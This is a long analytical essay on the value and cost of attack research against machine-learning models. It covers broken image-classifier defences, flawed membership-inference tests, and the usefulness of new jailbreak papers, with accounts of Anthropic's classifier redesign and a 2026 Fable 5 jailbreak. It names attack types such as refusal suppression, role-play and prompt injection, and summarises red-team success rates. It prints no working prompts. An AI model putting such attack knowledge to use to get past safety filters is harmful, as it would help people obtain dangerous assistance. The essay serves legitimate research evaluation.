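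The inner maximum is an attack in which the developer searches for the most damaging change to each image. The developer then adjusts the model to resist that change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the stronger of the two models classified 47 per cent of images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to about 3 per cent of its range. The other classified 15 per cent correctly against changes half as large. Even 47 per cent is poor for a classifier that would get about 95 per cent right without adversarial training or an attack. Adversarial training also proved hard to scale up and gave limited protection against other kinds of change.

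Adversarial training is the clearest case in this field of attack research improving a defence, because the model learns to resist only the attacks that the search during training can find. In 2020 a second group tested combinations of adversarial training with other defences and found that many were weaker than adversarial training alone, which they blamed on poor attacks during training.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost no defences had been tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen, though not always completely. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail, but they did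 not drop any that held up.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and mostly worked because they concentrated on the part of each defence that mattered. The team suspected that earlier attack papers were partly to blame for the weak testing, because those papers typically showed only the final, successful attack, which readers copied without learning how to adapt it. The 2020 paper therefore described the team's first guesses and the steps that led to each attack.

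The 2020 paper introduced almost no new techniques, but it overturned thirteen published claims and showed other people how to do the same. This is a reason not to simply prefer new types of attack. Rando's criteria allow for such work.

Also in 2020, other researchers released AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that anyone can run without tuning. It gave the field a common minimum test and let researchers compare defences over time. It could not replace adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate these, because each defence needs its own approach.

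### Why bad defences kept appearing

Better tools did not stop researchers from publishing broken defences. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) says he has broken more than 30 published defences. The post concerns two papers, accepted by a leading security conference in 2023 and 2024, that reported impossible results.

One of the two papers used images of handwritten digits, with the brightness of each pixel running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier shown the same grey square every time can only guess among ten digits, so its accuracy under attack cannot exceed about 10 per cent, but the paper reported more than 60 per cent. The other paper gave results for changes of 2.5, which are impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

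Carlini broke the 2024 defence by changing one line of its test code. The researchers added a component, and he broke that with one line too. When they sent a third version, he disabled it by removing a line. He thinks reviewers don't realise how hard the problem is. He also notes that hundreds or even thousands of people could do this kind of checking, but few bother. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such defence before he does.

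Despite its enormous size, the image literature therefore had too few attack papers that check published defences. This is in some tension with Zhang's view that attacks are the easier route to recognition. Perhaps checking someone else's defence earns less credit than announcing a new attack.

Carlini's examples are all defences that failed. In the talk he answers that objection by looking at the best defences. Top accuracy on CIFAR-10, as measured by AutoAttack, rose steadily until 2020, and a reader of the chart at that point might have expected it to reach about 90 per cent within a few years, but it levelled off.

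In the 2026 version of their position paper, Rando and colleagues still describe robustness to small pixel changes as largely unsolved, though they don't give a current score. Some attack work has become easier to automate. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a language-model agent broke 75 per cent of a set of image defences presented in simplified form, but only 13 per cent in their original code. Newer agents may well do better, in which case checking a defence may no longer depend on a few patient specialists.

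### How far the comparison with images holds

Defenders of language models carry the same burden of proof, and they make some of the same mistakes, such as testing a defence only against old attacks. But image research had an agreed limit on the attacker and a clear test of success, so AutoAttack could become a standard test and Carlini could show that progress had stopped. Jailbreak research has neither, so no one can draw an equivalent chart for it. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a language model. He accepts that text might be easier to defend, because it has far fewer possible inputs than images, but he worries that nobody could confirm a success.

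The difference also affects the value of new attacks. According to Carlini, there is basically one way to fool an image classifier, which is to follow the gradient. Once researchers knew how to do that properly, another attack paper added little unless it dealt with a new defence. Carlini contrasts image classifiers with ordinary software, where people have to find the bugs one by one. Jailbreaks are more like software bugs, so a varied collection of them is more useful than a varied collection of image attacks. This favours research on new kinds of jailbreak over small gains with old ones.

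The practical stakes differ too. As Carlini remarks, nobody is going to attack an image classifier to make it label a cat as guacamole, and researchers studied the problem mainly because it revealed something about how models fail. A jailbreak may give someone real help with a crime, so a developer has reason to want to know about a particular jailbreak even if it has no scientific interest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image defences, makes the related point that a spam filter that has to stop a real attacker with limited access needs very different tests from a self-driving car's vision system whose worst case someone wants to measure.

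### Membership inference on language models

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. The answer can matter to a writer who suspects that a company used a book without permission, or to a researcher who suspects that a model was trained on the test questions. The usual method scores each text, for example by how well the model predicts its words, and treats high-scoring texts as likely members of the training set.

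To test the method properly, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and comparable texts that were not (non-members), ideally assigned to the two groups at random. For most large models, they have no list of the training texts. In 2023 two teams tried to get around this. For members, they took texts from sources that developers commonly use, such as Wikipedia. For non-members, they took texts that appeared in the same sources after the developer finished collecting data. Both teams reported good results, and others adopted their data or built similar sets.

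In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed what was wrong with these tests by training a simple program to separate members from non-members by counting words, without using the language model. They compared the program's AUC with those reported for real attacks. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

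| Texts in the test | Reported attack (AUC) | Word counts alone (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Books in copyright | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Books out of copyright | 0.86 | at least 0.97 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

In the Wikipedia set, years were the most useful words for identifying non-members. A passage that mentions 2023 is likely to be newer than the training data, so anyone can guess it is a non-member. An attack that does well on this test may do so by detecting the age of the text, without revealing anything about what the model memorized.

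The problem is hard to remove. One of the two original teams, led by Meeus himself, had made sure its older books came from the same range of publication years. But Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied them, had changed the standard wording at the start and end of its files. Even after the researchers cut the first and last tenth of each book, word counts still reached 0.89, partly because books added later contained fewer offensive terms.

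Meeus and colleagues then used data that a developer had split at random before training. Word counts now did little better than guessing on most of the data, as they should with a random split. After removing heavily overlapping texts and computer code, they tested several attacks on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The older attacks did not do significantly better than chance, and neither did five newer ones whose inventors had reported improving on them.

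The newer attacks may still have some value. Internet texts overlap so much that a supposed non-member may contain passages the model saw in training, which makes the task harder. An earlier study found that, in the Wikipedia part of the data, on average about a third of the seven-word sequences in non-members also occurred in the training set. But there is no good evidence that a method is better if it looks better only on a flawed test.

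Here a large number of papers made the evidence worse. Each new attack seemed to confirm that the method worked, and each comparison with an earlier attack used data that could not support it. Other researchers then used the same kind of data to judge privacy protections and methods for making models forget. Duan and colleagues gave the first public warning in early 2024, but new attacks with the same problem were still appearing that September. Researchers continue to propose attacks, such as *AttenMIA* (2026) and *G-Drift MIA* (2026). Both cite the paper by Duan and colleagues, so the warning has reached people developing new attacks.

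The shared test sets and judges in jailbreak research have a similar weakness. Like the word counter, sending a chatbot the plain request many times is a baseline that shows how well a method can appear to work without doing what its inventors claim. Checking these baselines early would have saved much work in both fields.

However, a bad test does less damage to a jailbreak paper than to a membership inference paper. If a model gives someone working instructions for a crime, an expert can read them and confirm that the attack succeeded, even if the overall success rate is wrong. With membership inference, the company usually has not released the training set, so a single apparent success may mean nothing. But a developer can set aside texts at random before training, which provides a fair test for every later membership inference attack. Jailbreak researchers cannot copy this remedy directly.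 Rando and colleagues also list unlimited attacks as a difficulty for jailbreaks but not for membership inference. Even a perfectly chosen set of requests cannot cover everything an attacker might type.

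## Do new attacks make models more robust?

Jailbreak research could pay off better than those earlier fields did, because developers have products to protect and a practical use for attacks. Its supporters make four main claims. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that strong attacks expose defences that only look robust. Zhou and colleagues treat attacks as material for building defences. Zhang describes the view that researchers have to map threats before they can defend against them, but accepts it only for young research areas. Some of Rando's colleagues think that work on jailbreaks trains people for harder problems. Van hamme says the same in *Jailbreaking*, an undated post for the security company Blue41.

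Rando and colleagues point out that developers can reduce typical failures without improving worst-case robustness. A new attack can therefore be useful to a developer even if it only helps reduce typical failures.

### Exposing false claims of robustness

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) re-tested twelve published defences and got past all of them. The attack success rate was above 90 per cent for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero. Anyone who chose one of these defences for its published score would have had much less protection than they thought. Ten of the twelve were tested against prompt injection, so most of the evidence is not directly about jailbreaks. But the two tested against jailbreaks, one of them Circuit Breakers, failed on 98 and 100 per cent of requests.

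This kind of work does not obviously need a stream of new attacks. The researchers say they proposed no fundamentally new attack, and that existing ideas were enough once carefully adapted to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about image defences in 2020. In both cases, the scarce resource was skilled people's time to work on each defence.

There is still a case for some new attacks, since earlier attack papers supplied many of the existing ideas. Attacks also go out of date, as *Jailbreak Foundry*'s results on GPT-5.1 showed. Testers therefore need a modest collection of strong attacks, updated as models change, but maintaining it probably takes far fewer papers than researchers now write.

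A growing stock of published jailbreaks can even mislead people about how robust a defence is. Many teams test a new defence on a fixed list of old attacks, and some also use examples of those attacks to build it. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, defences that report near-zero attack success rates on public test sets are often among the easiest to break. Adding another attack to the list makes the test longer, but the attacks still aren't adapted to the defence. The researchers would prefer that people who propose a defence spend time trying to break it by hand, then release it in a form that outsiders can easily attack.

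They also defend publishing their own methods. They concede that others could misuse the methods, but think secrecy would be more dangerous because people would go on deploying defences that do not work. This argument is good for a paper that overturns a claim someone relies on, but poor for one that tries a variant only on an old model that everyone already knows is weak.

### What an attack is worth to a defender

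Breaking a bad defence does not by itself produce a better one. Zhou and colleagues ask which attacks most help a defender build a replacement. They start from the function *v*(*S*), the measured safety of a system whose defence uses examples from the set of attacks *S*.

Because the gain from an attack depends on what else is in *S*, they average it with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation. For an attack *a* among *n* attacks, it is:

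φ(*a*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *a*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of attacks that leaves out *a*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of attacks in *S*. The first bracket weights each set by the probability that exactly its members come before *a* when the attacks are added one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding *a* over all possible orders.

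Zhou and colleagues compare it with two simpler measures: the gain from using *a* alone and the loss from removing *a* from the full set.

Suppose there are three attacks, A, B and C, and *v* is zero when the defender has none of them. A or B alone raises *v* to 0.4, and so do both together, because they expose the same failure. C adds 0.2 whichever of the others the defender has, so all three together raise *v* to 0.6.

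| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when used alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Loss when removed from the full set | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A joins before B in half of the possible orders and adds 0.4. In the other half, B has already exposed the failure and A adds nothing, so A's average is 0.2. B's average is also 0.2, and C adds 0.2 in every order. All three have the same Shapley value, but a defender who has the full set would lose nothing by dropping A and 0.2 by dropping C.

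The choice of measure affects which attacks a defender picks. A defender who had room for only two and ranked them by the value of each on its own would pick A and B and reach 0.4, although A and C would reach 0.6.

The Shapley value is also the wrong measure for judging a new paper. Suppose A is already public and B is a variant newly submitted to a conference. B adds nothing to the defence, but its Shapley value is 0.2 because the formula splits the credit between the two attacks regardless of which came first. A third copy would reduce each copy's share to about 0.13 and leave the defence at 0.6. In a literature full of variants, every paper could have a positive Shapley value even if defences did not improve. A fairer measure of a new attack is its gain over everything already published, which is close to what Rando asks for.

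### Success rate and defence utility

Zhou and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.215 between attack success rate and defence utility. The correlation uses the utility of each category alone, so it does not involve the Shapley value. Kendall's measure, which is based on how many pairs of attacks the two rankings put in the same order, was 0.190. The rankings therefore agreed on roughly 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

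Optimised strings succeeded on 62 per cent of requests and had a utility of 0.846. Refusal suppression attacks, which discourage the model from declining, succeeded on 27 per cent and had the highest utility, 0.904. Role-play never succeeded and had a utility of 0.890.

The top seven utility scores, from refusal suppression down to optimised strings, lie within 0.06 of one another, so the ranking exaggerates the differences and a slightly different test could reorder them. With ten categories, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the Spearman correlation runs very roughly from −0.5 to 0.7. The test therefore doesn't show whether success and utility are unrelated or fairly closely related.

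The role-play result is more reliable because it does not depend on exact ranks. An attack that never worked produced a defence about as good as the best. One possible reason is that the defence consists of example attacks in the model's context, and even an example that the model already refuses may make it more likely to refuse other attacks. If so, most attacks would make about equally good examples, and the narrow spread of scores suggests that many of them did. Retraining the model's weights instead might produce a different ranking.

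Zhou and colleagues also tested sets of attacks on another small model, Ministral-3-8B, with the same kind of defence. The utility score in this test weighted the fall in successful jailbreaks at 0.8 and the avoidance of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) at 0.2. The undefended model scored 0.196 because it rarely over-refused.

| How the defender chose the attacks | Utility with two | Utility with four |
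|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest ASR | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Highest utility when used alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Largest loss when removed | 0.645 | 0.562 |
| Search for the best set | 0.854 | 0.940 |

The random sets of four did worse than the random sets of two. This may be chance, since there were only five sets of each size, but it is a reason not to assume that more attack data always helps. Choosing attacks by their individual utility did little or no better than choosing at random, as expected from the example with A, B and C.

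The ASR figures fit the paper's headline less well. Two attacks chosen by success rate did slightly worse than random pairs, but four chosen that way scored 0.861, and three of them also belonged to the best set of four. So success rate was a fairly good guide when choosing four attacks but not two. The search also had an advantage, because it chose its sets using the same score reported in the table.

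Simulated problems, each with 20 imaginary attacks, gave a similar result. For sets of three or more, picking the attacks with the highest exact Shapley values captured about 61 to 69 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice. Adding attacks one at a time, always choosing the one with the largest gain, captured 83 to 85 per cent. The simulated attacks were designed to overlap, so these results show how overlap affects a ranking but not how much real jailbreaks overlap.

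Measuring defence utility takes a lot of work. Calculating exact Shapley values for ten attacks would mean building and testing a defence for all 1,024 possible sets. Zhou and colleagues reduced the work by training a program to predict the results. With a third small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a defence that retrained its weights, testing 150 sets was enough for the predictions to correlate at about 0.91 with the measured scores. Testing 150 sets is still a lot to add to a paper about one new attack.

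The study shows that attacks can help build a defence. It provides much less evidence on whether the field needs new attacks, since all ten categories came from existing papers. Its utility score also does not measure worst-case robustness, because the test attacks did not adapt to each defence.

### Keeping defences up to date

*The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested three defences, including Circuit Breakers, that train models on fixed collections of attacks, and concluded that such training does not generalise. It draws a parallel with adversarial training for image classifiers, which gave meaningful robustness only when developers searched for new attacks as they trained. If the same is true of language models, developers would gain more from a fast, reliable way to generate strong attacks than from another batch of prompts. An incremental paper that exploits a familiar weakness could still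 contribute if it greatly reduced the computation needed to find such attacks.

Fresh examples seem more helpful against ordinary users. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, 2025) collected real conversations with language models over ten months, including harmless requests and jailbreak attempts. Jailbreak detectors trained at one point did poorly on later attacks. Retraining the detector every week cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless requests.

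This is good evidence that a defence can benefit from a steady supply of new attacks. But these attacks came from users, and the detector labelled the new examples itself. Piet found that universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for this to work. An attack designed specifically to fool the detector would be a harder test.

Papers still have one advantage over user traffic, which is that a researcher can report an attack before a user tries it. A company that learns only from its users finds out after someone has tried the attack, and perhaps after it has worked. An early warning may be very valuable when the attack could get a model to help with a biological weapon, because one success could be disastrous.

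### Mapping threats and training researchers

The argument for early warning is similar to the argument that attacks help map threats, which Zhang supports with examples. A survey of attacks on speech-recognition systems showed which parts a defence would have to cover. Even mathematical guarantees for image classifiers relied on earlier attacks, because researchers needed to know which changes to an image the guarantee should protect against.

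Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy already provides much of this map for chatbots, and another example of a well-documented type of attack adds little to it. The argument is much stronger for agents, which can cause harm through their tools and memory as well as through what they write.

Most papers on new jailbreaks contribute a method, but few release a test set for it, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a safety filter for live traffic. Defenders need these test sets because the usual benchmarks stay fixed as new jailbreaks appear, so a filter can do well on them and still miss recent threats. Without a test set, a defender may have to rebuild the attack from the paper, and *Jailbreak Foundry* found that this can weaken the attack considerably.

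Van hamme doubts that attackers will concentrate on jailbreaks. He thinks someone with bad intentions would rather download an open model whose refusals someone else has already removed, since the removal is permanent and there are no filters to get past. He also writes that companies do not care about jailbreaking, and that he can't entirely disagree, because a jailbroken model revealed little that people couldn't find elsewhere. His post cites nothing later than 2024, and he expected the risk to grow as models became more capable. Anthropic, at least, now clearly does care, since it has put well over a thousand hours of human testing into a single safeguard.

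He argues that the research builds knowledge and expertise that people will need later. He works for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Rando's colleagues, who have no such obvious interest, told him something similar.

There is some anecdotal support. Rando and Carlini both became known partly for attacking models, and their 2026 position paper lists them as Anthropic staff. That doesn't show that incremental papers played a part. A student could learn the same skills by trying to break a newly published defence, and the result would be useful whether or not the defence held. Carlini complains that too few people do this.

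### Have published attacks changed deployed safeguards?

If attack papers make models safer in practice, some developers should have changed a safeguard in response to one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how attacks changed a safeguard at Anthropic. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that the company trains on artificial examples generated from written rules. The filters in this paper are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

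The previous version used one filter for the user's message and another for the model's response. Further testing revealed two classes of attack that could get past both filters, partly because the second filter judged the response without seeing the request. Anthropic then replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response in the context of the conversation. Two later versions of this design needed much less compute.

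Testers tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it produced an answer that met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
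|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, compared with 0.38 per cent for the first published version. The final version also used 3.5 per cent as much computing power as the separate filters. Anthropic seems to have made its safeguard stronger without inconveniencing users more.

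The improvement in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. If the final version had been no stronger than the separate filters, testers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but more than one time in ten they would have found one or none by luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty rules between versions. The bounty did not reveal everything either, since experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

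The redesign is still a clear case of attacks leading to a change in a safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues say their own additional testing uncovered the weaknesses, and they don't credit a published attack paper with prompting the redesign. They thank paid testers recruited with help from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, as well as the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI. Some of these people have probably borrowed from jailbreak papers, but the account doesn't show how much.

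Published research did contribute in other ways. The final version uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Academics and company researchers had been publishing work on these for years. Academic studies had also found that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. Anthropic checked this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one attack and 49 per cent with the other.

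The gap between those last two figures worried Cunningham and colleagues, who concluded that attackers could probably find new methods that did less damage to the model's abilities. This is an argument for some incremental work. A variant that succeeds no more often than its predecessor but gets much better answers could matter more to a developer than a five-point gain in ASR, and a paper that reported only the success rate would miss the improvement.

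The filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* improved in a different way. It is a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that a team updated six times while it was in use. The surrounding system monitors live traffic for unfamiliar forms of jailbreak and for harmful subjects that the filter doesn't yet cover. When it confirms a failure of either kind, it starts a new round of updates, largely without human involvement. The researchers tested the updated filter on three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects that had come up during this process. As in Piet's study, the new attacks came from traffic rather than papers.

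Published attacks may have more influence than these accounts suggest. Rando and colleagues say companies patch closed models as new attacks come out and often don't report the changes. A researcher who finds that a published jailbreak has stopped working can't tell whether the company read the paper, saw the attack in its traffic, or happened to release a better model. Shen and colleagues faced this problem when the ChatGPT update of November 2023 blocked many of the prompts they had collected. Those prompts were already circulating on public websites, so OpenAI could have found them without academic help.

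Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by recording whether each change to a safeguard began with a paper, a bounty report, an internal test or live traffic. They could publish the totals for each source without revealing how any safeguard works.

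## What does the volume cost reviewers, developers and the public?

The evidence on how the volume affects each group is uneven. Conferences publish detailed figures on reviewing but don't report attack papers separately. Anthropic has described how it handles jailbreak reports, but not how much work they take. Claims about the danger to the public rest mostly on reasoning, because nobody seems to have counted crimes that depended on a published attack.

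### Reviewers

The large machine-learning conferences have grown so fast that reviewers struggle to keep up. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the main programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions, about twice the 12,107 that Wikipedia's *International Conference on Machine Learning* gives for the year before. The table's ICLR figures come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an outside count that differs slightly from the conference's own.

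| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,809 | 5,343 | 27.0 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6 |

NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers for its main programme, or about one per paper. If each paper gets four reviews, each reviewer has to write roughly four. The organisers say recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in private.

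ICML explains that when review scores are noisy, authors may submit more borderline papers and hope to get lucky. Suppose a paper has a one in four chance of acceptance at each conference and receives four reviews per submission. If its authors resubmit it until it is accepted, it will need four submissions and 16 reviews on average. A weaker paper with a one in eight chance will need 32 reviews. Rejecting weak papers therefore saves little reviewing time if the authors resubmit them elsewhere, which is a point in favour of Rando's decision to address researchers before they start a project.

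The conference totals cover every topic in machine learning, so they don't show how much of the load comes from attack papers. They also leave out the security conferences, where Zhang found about two attack papers for every defence paper.

An incremental attack paper may well take more effort than most to review properly. In explaining its 2027 submission rules, ICLR separates a paper's correctness from its significance and notes that checking correctness can take a huge amount of work. To check that a new attack really beats an old one, a reviewer would have to examine the judge, the attempt budget, the target model and the comparison attack, since any of them could explain the gain. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, also expects authors to explain how general and practical their attack is, and reviewers then have to assess those claims.

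Conference organisers complain about papers that are small variations on a theme. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say these "thinly sliced contributions" burden reviewers without necessarily advancing the field. Their complaint is about machine learning papers in general. ICML now requires authors who submit several related papers to cite and discuss each one in the others, or risk having all of them rejected without review. The rule applies only to papers that share an author, so 20 teams could each submit a variant of the same jailbreak without breaking it.

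### The patch-and-variation cycle

For developers, the cycle begins when someone publishes an attack or reports it privately. The developer trains the model, or a filter around it, on examples of the attack, and the attack succeeds less often. Then someone finds that a small change in wording or format makes it work again, and writes another paper. The user-written prompts that Shen and colleagues collected went through much the same cycle after an update to ChatGPT.

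The cycle continues because a patch covers inputs that resemble the examples, while the underlying weakness covers many more. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, describes an experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on attacks that work because a model treats outside text as text it should trust. Rewriting that text in a way that people would barely notice cut the average success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. An equally slight change may therefore revive an attack that a developer has blocked. The researchers expect defence against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to distinguish the sources of text.

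Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company patched one jailbreak. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the US government, Amazon and others, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Variants of the technique may get past the classifier more often.

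The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many. If a patch wrongly blocked one extra request in a thousand on a service that handles ten million harmless coding requests a day, it would interrupt 10,000 of them every day, whether or not anyone tried the attack. This burden falls on users as well as the developer, and it can grow with each patch.

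Developers also have to decide which reports to deal with first, and Anthropic says the industry has no agreed standard for this. The company is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a programme on HackerOne for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy that Anthropic says "carries real costs" in its dealings with customers.

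These are substantial commitments, but Anthropic does not say how many reports it receives, how long each takes to handle or how many begin with an academic paper. Much of the work would be necessary even if academics stopped publishing, because criminals and curious users would keep looking for jailbreaks. For each incremental paper, developers also have to check whether existing patches already cover the new variant. That could take a few minutes with a good automated test, or much longer if someone has to rebuild the attack first.

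### What one more attack adds to the danger

The danger from a new jailbreak depends on what attackers could already do without it. Anthropic applies this principle in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four parts:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
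- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something valuable. The same answer today rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

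Similar reasoning applies to a new paper. Let *c*(*a*) be the usefulness of the help an attacker can get with the new attack *a*, and let *c*₀ be the usefulness of the best help available without it. The second quantity includes help from textbooks, older jailbreaks and open models whose refusals someone has removed. Then, leaving aside differences in effort:

added danger of *a* = the larger of 0 and *c*(*a*) − *c*₀

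A variant that gets the same answers from the same model makes almost no difference to an attacker. A higher success rate doesn't change this much, because an attacker can try again. If an old attack works on 50 per cent of attempts and a new one on 55 per cent, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is about 97 per cent with the old attack and 98 per cent with the new one. The gain matters more if it comes from requests on which every earlier attack fails.

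Some incremental papers could still be dangerous. If a developer has blocked all the older attacks on a powerful new model, a variant that gets through restores access to abilities that may not be available elsewhere. A variant may also be easier to use, or degrade the model's answers less, a possibility that worried Cunningham and colleagues.

Publishing an attack can also make it more dangerous, even if the attack itself doesn't change. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public.

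The scale is an early draft, covers only cybersecurity and comes from a company with an interest in how people rate jailbreaks of its models. It estimates potential danger, so even a perfect version would not measure the harm that published attacks have caused.

### Can the papers be both useless and dangerous?

Critics who call attack papers both worthless and risky need to explain how both can be true. A jailbreak that produces only useless answers adds almost no danger. If a jailbreak gets real help with a serious crime, the developer needs to know about it, so a paper that reveals it has value.

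A paper can teach researchers nothing and still be dangerous. For example, it may help criminals by turning a well-known weakness into an easy-to-use tool. The model's developer would benefit from hearing about the tool, but a private report would be enough.

The two complaints are easier to reconcile across a whole literature because they can apply to different papers. Suppose 95 of 100 new papers describe attacks that add nothing and five describe serious ones. A team that can test ten papers a week needs ten weeks to test them all. If it tests them in random order, the average serious attack waits about five weeks. The 95 empty attacks don't help criminals directly, but testing them gives criminals more time to use the other five. A quick check that picked out the likely serious attacks would remove most of the delay.

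The same example can also support defenders of attack research, because the five serious attacks came from the same literature as the other 95. Discouraging all 100 papers would have left the developer without a warning about any of the five. The critics' case is stronger if researchers can tell early whether an attack is serious. They often can, by reading the model's answers and checking whether an older attack or a weaker model gives the same help.

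### How automation changes the costs

AI tools have made papers much easier to write than to review. ICLR says these tools can generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify the main claims. About 20 per cent of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author who qualified as a reviewer. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, though it says many were excellent. Under its 2027 rules, each author can submit at most 20 papers, only one of which can lack an author qualified to review.

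Incremental attack papers look unusually easy to automate. An agent can vary an existing attack, run it against a model, have another model judge the results and write up the success rate, without anyone reading the target model's responses. ICLR adds that current AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions even when their results are correct. If so, automation will probably produce more variants of existing attacks before it produces many new ideas.

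Agents can also turn published descriptions into working code, as they did for *Jailbreak Foundry*. Leaving code out of a paper therefore protects the public less than it used to, although attacks rebuilt from the text alone were weaker on average. As agents improve, every attack already in print becomes easier to use, which raises *c*₀ and reduces what one more variant can add.

Agents that help devise attacks also strengthen the critics' case, but only for variants that the agents can find reliably. If attackers and developers can both generate a variant on demand, a paper describing it is less dangerous and less useful, but reviewers still have to read it.

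Automation can also help with the extra work. Software does most of the updating of the filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, and similar systems could test new variants as they appear. Agarwal and colleagues allow reviewers to use language models if the authors consent, while ICLR is concerned that reviewers are handing over too much of the job to them. People still have to decide whether an answer would help a criminal and whether a finding is important, and their time is likely to remain scarce.

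### The Fable 5 dispute

A jailbreak claim can also lead to the public losing access to a model, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. The claim came from Amazon's researchers, not from an academic paper. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

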